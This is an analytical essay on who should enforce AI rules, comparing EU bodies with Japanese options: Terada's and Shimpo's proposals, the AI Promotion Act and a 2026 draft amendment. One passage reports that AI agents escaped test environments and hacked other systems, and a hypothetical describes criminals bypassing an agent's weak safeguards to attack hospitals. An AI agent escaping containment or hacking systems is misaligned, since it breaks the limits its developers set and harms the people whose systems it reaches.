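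The European Data Innovation Board is much weaker because it only advises. The EU created it under the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023 and regulates services that pass data between those who hold it and those who want to use it. National authorities supervise these services, and the Board brings those authorities together with the Commission and other EU bodies. The later Data Act also involves the Board in developing open standards for exchanging data between industries.

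In 2023 Terada and Itakura published a paper on the direction and problems of setting up the Board. In a 2025 paper, they suggest that Japan consider certifying data intermediaries and giving users a legal right to certain industrial data. These proposals concern the rules more than the regulator. A Japanese board of this kind could help with coordination, which is another of Terada's premises, but it would do little for political neutrality if its members came from the ministries.

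### The Digital Markets Act

The EU chose central enforcement for the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission decides which companies the law covers, investigates them and can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. National competition authorities may help with investigations but do not make the final decision. Terada and Itakura wrote about the draft law in 2021. In April 2025 the Commission imposed its first fines under the Act, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta.

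Central enforcement avoids the GDPR's dependence on one small country's regulator, but it gives cases to the EU's executive, the Commission. Commissioners may not take instructions from their home governments, and the European Parliament can vote the whole Commission out of office. But the Commission also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade agreements with the United States, whose government attacked the fines. Because it both makes policy and enforces the law, the Commission is more like a Japanese ministry than the Federal Network Agency. For its smartphone law, Japan chose an enforcer further removed from trade and industrial policy than the Commission is.

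### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act combines the two approaches. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as software that an employer buys to sort job applications. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises the AI Office and the national authorities and tries to keep their decisions consistent, but it does not decide cases.

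The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but the AI Office has no comparable independence from the Commission. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Office about dangerous models, but the Commission decides what to do. The EU has therefore not applied the independence requirement to itself in the field where its own powers are greatest.

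On 27 January 2024, three days after the European Commission formally decided to create the AI Office, Terada gave a talk on the political agreement over the EU's AI Act and the problems facing the office. In 2025 she and Itakura analysed the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code has something in common with German youth protection. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies and other groups, and a company that signs it can use it to show that it follows the law. But the European Commission supervises the result, whereas Germany gives that role to a commission outside the government.

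Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The Act also covers providers outside the EU that supply AI systems there (Japan's mission to the EU, *EU AI規則の概要*, 2024).

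The first serious test may come soon. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

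National authorities have less to enforce so far because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities. The government then chose the Federal Network Agency, and its bill of February 2026 made the agency the main supervisor and central contact point. Financial regulators and existing product safety authorities would remain responsible for AI systems in their own fields. Germany could build on an agency that already had engineers, court-like procedures and experience with several industries. Japan has no such agency, and would have to create one or extend the work of a more specialised body.

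The bill also provides for an independent chamber within the agency to oversee AI in sensitive areas such as policing, migration and the courts. Germany's data protection authorities objected because they read the AI Act as giving them that work.

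## Who should oversee AI in Japan

Japan first has to decide whether AI needs its own regulator. Terada has supported the idea more firmly in some years than in others.

### Terada's position since 2019

In her July 2019 article, Terada says an independent regulator is necessary. She discusses the rules themselves in *AI とガバナンス(規制)の枠組み* (2019), where she argues that Japan should plan for the transition, in which AI gradually changes existing systems, and leave the rules for a society full of AI until later. She also wants regulation to protect fields where people must stay responsible and AI should not replace them.

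In the 2020 book, Terada prefers soft law for the time being, meaning guidelines and principles without legal force. But she thinks binding rules may be better for work that a person must answer for. Her example is air traffic control, where she finds that AI cannot yet fully replace controllers. A binding rule would require an airport to keep a controller in charge even when it was short of staff, whereas a guideline could only advise this.

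She also sees a need for an independent body that could monitor how information flows and how the administration makes decisions. Such a body would watch the state at least as closely as it watched AI companies. For instance, it might ask why a welfare office followed a program's advice to refuse someone a benefit. Terada expects a mix of state institutions and private organisations to regulate AI.

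In October 2022, at a communications ministry study group, Terada commented on the EU's draft AI rules, which sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. She asked who would do the sorting, and whether there would be a new AI review committee or the data protection commission might cover AI too. She did not answer these questions. She raised them in a passage about how EU member states would apply the law, though they can look like a suggestion for Japan because she used the Japanese name of Japan's own commission, the PPC.

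Terada was clearer about the danger of strict rules. She noted that soft law in Japan has often worked like hard law because official requests for self-restraint are so effective, so tighter regulation could go too far. This argument is a little awkward for her, because the ministries' hidden leverage over firms is also a reason to want a regulator outside them.

Her later work listed in KAKEN includes a December 2024 article on promoting AI in Japan and the EU, and a 2025 paper with Itakura on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become world standards. The 2025 paper's title also mentions the progress of Japan's AI regulation and its impact on industry. Neither title names a preferred regulator.

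### Three designs

Japan has three main options. It can coordinate AI policy from a headquarters of ministers, create a specialist commission, or give existing regulators more powers.

| | Headquarters | AI commission | Existing regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The prime minister and other ministers | Members, by joint vote | The minister or commission in charge of each field |
| Who can overrule | The Diet, by changing the law or bringing down the Cabinet | Courts in single cases and the Diet by statute, but no minister | Courts and the Diet; a minister can also overrule a bureau, but not a commission |
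| Expertise | Officials, outside advisers and a testing institute | Its own specialists, if it can recruit them | Strong on the field, weaker on AI models |
| What it can compel | Little by itself; orders to firms need a further law | Whatever its statute allows, such as tests before sale | Whatever each field's law allows, mostly where firms use AI |

Terada comes closest to supporting the commission, though her book is more cautious than the July 2019 article and leaves open whether Japan needs a new body. She does not reject the other two designs. She expects a mixture of regulators, which would need some coordination, and a commission could work alongside sector regulators.

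A headquarters could not do the monitoring Terada describes, because its members run the administration it would have to watch. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, heads the present headquarters, for example. As communications minister in 2016, she would not rule out ordering a broadcaster off the air.

### Shimpo's commission

Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, proposed a specific commission in 2023. In *AI 規正論*, he argues that voluntary guidelines help companies that already care about good governance and can afford it, while others treat them as reference material. He also fears that Japanese firms will end up obeying European standards because they have none of their own.

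His answer borrows from product safety. Japan already requires a safety mark, the PSE mark, on electrical goods. For AI, the scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. A statute defines which AI systems need approval.
2. The commission sets technical standards for those systems and for how their makers manage risk.
3. The commission's certification arm checks whether a system and its maker meet the standards, a process known as conformity assessment.
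4. A system that passes carries a mark. Companies may not sell or offer a covered system without it.

The commission would be based on Article 3 of the National Government Organisation Act and would also supervise AI in the public sector, which makes it similar to Terada's monitoring body. Shimpo wants the certification arm inside the commission because foreign authorities may not accept certificates from a private body. He blames private certification for Japan's failure to have its privacy mark recognised under the EU's data protection law.

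Shimpo concedes that the PSE mark suits appliances better than online services, that other countries may call the scheme a trade barrier, and that international standards will probably arrive before Japanese ones. A model that writes software is also much harder to test than a kettle, because its dangerous uses depend on what people later ask it to do.

Shimpo would also have the commission promote AI policy, for example through sandboxes, which let companies try out new technology under relaxed rules. From Terada's point of view, this is another weakness of the proposal, because it would give the commission the same double role that makes a ministry a doubtful regulator.

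### The case for existing laws

George Shishido, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Tokyo, would put most AI rules in the laws that already govern each field. For example, medical law would cover AI that reads X-rays, and financial law would cover AI that approves loans. In *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見* (2024), he argues that people have not yet used AI enough to discover its problems, so a general AI law would probably regulate too much or too little.

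Terada would directly regulate risks that appear in many fields, rather than leave everything to individual sectors. Measures would include audits for providers of general-purpose AI. Terada also rejects the view that binding law always harms innovation, since vague guidelines can make companies just as uncertain.

Shishido agrees with Terada that establishing the organisation responsible for the rules matters more than what the rules contain. But he calls for a "control tower" to sort out problems across the whole government, and says nothing about making it independent. Terada took part in a research project that Shishido led from 2022.

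The government's own case for light regulation is fairly recent. In early 2024, the ruling party and the Cabinet Office's AI team both recommended rules for large AI models. By February 2025, a government study group had dropped the idea. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka attributes the reversal to the complexity of AI risks, the difficulty of assessing advanced models and deregulation under Donald Trump. The ruling party had also lost its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious laws harder to pass.

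The study group preferred existing laws and voluntary action by companies. According to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024), it wanted legal regulation only where voluntary action could not be expected. Under the official summary (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会), each industry's laws would cover AI in core services, while a stronger central coordinating body (a "control tower") would oversee the whole.

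Habuka finds this reasonable because he thinks AI mostly amplifies risks that existing law already covers. But he warns that companies that cooperate might face criticism for what they disclose, while those that refuse escape scrutiny. A regulator that cannot compel companies to cooperate cannot easily prevent that.

### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. The act created the AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and all other ministers. According to a Cabinet Office summary, the headquarters can ask other government bodies for cooperation, and the government sets its policies in a national AI plan.

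The Act gives the state few powers over companies, and in effect it put administrative guidance for AI into a statute. As the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (unconnected with Jiji Press) explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), Article 16 lets the state gather information, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and then give guidance and advice. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy, but they face no penalty for refusing.

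For technical knowledge, the government relies heavily on the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models. Minutes of the government's AI expert panel list the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, under the Information-technology Promotion Agency. This agency is legally an "independent administrative agency", which, despite the name, is quite different from an independent commission. It has some freedom in running its affairs, but the economy minister sets its goals. The institute therefore provides the specialist judgement that Terada asks for, but not the independence. A Cabinet Office paper of April 2026 lists strengthening the institute as one of six topics for the revised national plan.

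Coordination has become more complicated since the Act. On 20 October 2026 the Cabinet set up another body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, under the chief cabinet secretary and the AI minister. Eight ministers hold its 13 ministerial seats, according to Akinai (春夏冬) in *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置* (2026). At its first meeting two days later, when the headquarters had already existed for over a year, outside experts called for a clearly identified lead body for regulation, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports in *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026).

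### The draft amendment

The government had already decided to revisit the Act. A seven-member working group chaired by Shishido first met on 28 October 2026. Its members include Terada's Hitotsubashi colleague Naoto Ikegai, but not Terada herself.

Members said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some cases but not in others. One pointed out that Article 16 applies only after AI has violated someone's rights, which is late for a large cyberattack. Another noted that industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI, so nothing regulates a model during development. This is a gap in Shishido's sector approach. Members were also wary of an AI law that tried to cover every risk.

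The working group's outline of 18 November also records that some companies, which it does not name, refused to cooperate with a government inquiry under Article 16. Their refusal weakens Terada's 2022 point about the force of official requests, since an AI developer, unlike a broadcaster, needs no licence.

*AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), also from Nihon Jiji Shimbun, describes the outline. Companies that provide highly capable AI would have to take safety measures against a narrow set of risks: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, and serious harm from unexpected behaviour by the AI. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover other risks. The companies would also have to report serious harm and answer official requests for information. The state could recommend measures and then issue orders, and the AI Safety Institute would have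 a larger role.

Two limits are important:

- The law would apply to foreign providers if enough people in Japan used their services. A company that merely built another firm's AI into its own product would probably have lighter duties.
- Penalties would be indirect. A company would not face punishment simply for having poor safeguards, but only for refusing to report or to do what the state then told it to do.

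The outline leaves out the size of the penalties and the level of capability at which the duties begin. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and California's law sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. One member of the working group argued that developers will need less computing power over time, so Japan should also measure what models can do. Doing so would make the regulator rely even more on expert testing.

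On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the draft bill. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Jiji reports that it would introduce penalties and a duty to prevent cyberattacks, apparently aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese summary of Kyodo's report also mentions a duty to report serious incidents.

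These reports and the detailed account of the earlier outline identify the enforcer only as "the state". Unless the bill gives the powers to a new or existing commission, they will go to the prime minister or another minister. The government has therefore worked out most of the rules before saying publicly who will apply them, although Terada regards the choice of rules and the choice of enforcer as a single problem.

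The choice matters because AI companies could easily capture their regulator. The working group heard from six of these companies. Anthropic's Japanese branch supported binding rules and government supervision for the most advanced developers, while Google opposed duties that would apply before a product is released. The outline matches many of the companies' requests, including protection for trade secrets and consistency with foreign rules, though these may simply be good ideas.

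### A cyberattack under each system

Suppose a foreign company offers an AI agent that many people in Japan use. Criminals use the agent to break into several hospitals and shut down their record systems. Security researchers had warned the company that the agent's safeguards were easy to bypass, but the company did nothing.

Under the 2025 law, the state could investigate because the attack harmed people's rights. It could ask the company for its test results and advise it to improve the safeguards, but the law would impose no penalty if the company ignored both. Police could pursue the criminals, and the PPC could examine how the hospitals had protected patients' data, but neither would deal with the weakness in the agent.

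The draft amendment would have required the company to take precautions before the attack. Afterwards, the company would have had to report the harm and hand over the information that the state requested. The AI Safety Institute might have tested the agent, depending on its new role. The state could then have recommended stronger safeguards and, if necessary, ordered them. But if the company complied then, it would have paid no penalty for having ignored the warnings. This encourages the company to cooperate after an attack, but gives it less reason to spend money preventing one.

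Under Shimpo's commission, the company would have needed a certificate before offering the agent in Japan, if the law covered it. The assessors might have found the weakness, or the criminals might have used a method nobody had thought to test. After the attack, the commissioners would vote on what to do, and no minister could stop them for the sake of trade talks with the company's home country. But they would be judging a product their own staff had approved, so they might be tempted to play down the failure. Separating the certifiers from the people who investigate incidents would reduce this risk.

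None of the three systems would compensate the hospitals by itself. A separate government panel, also under Shishido, began discussing liability for AI agents on 24 November and hopes to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).

The case for a commission is weakest while the attack is still under way, when a minister's speed matters most. Members of the working group raised the idea of emergency orders for threats to public safety. One solution would be to let a minister suspend the agent for a few days and require an independent commission to decide whether to extend the suspension.
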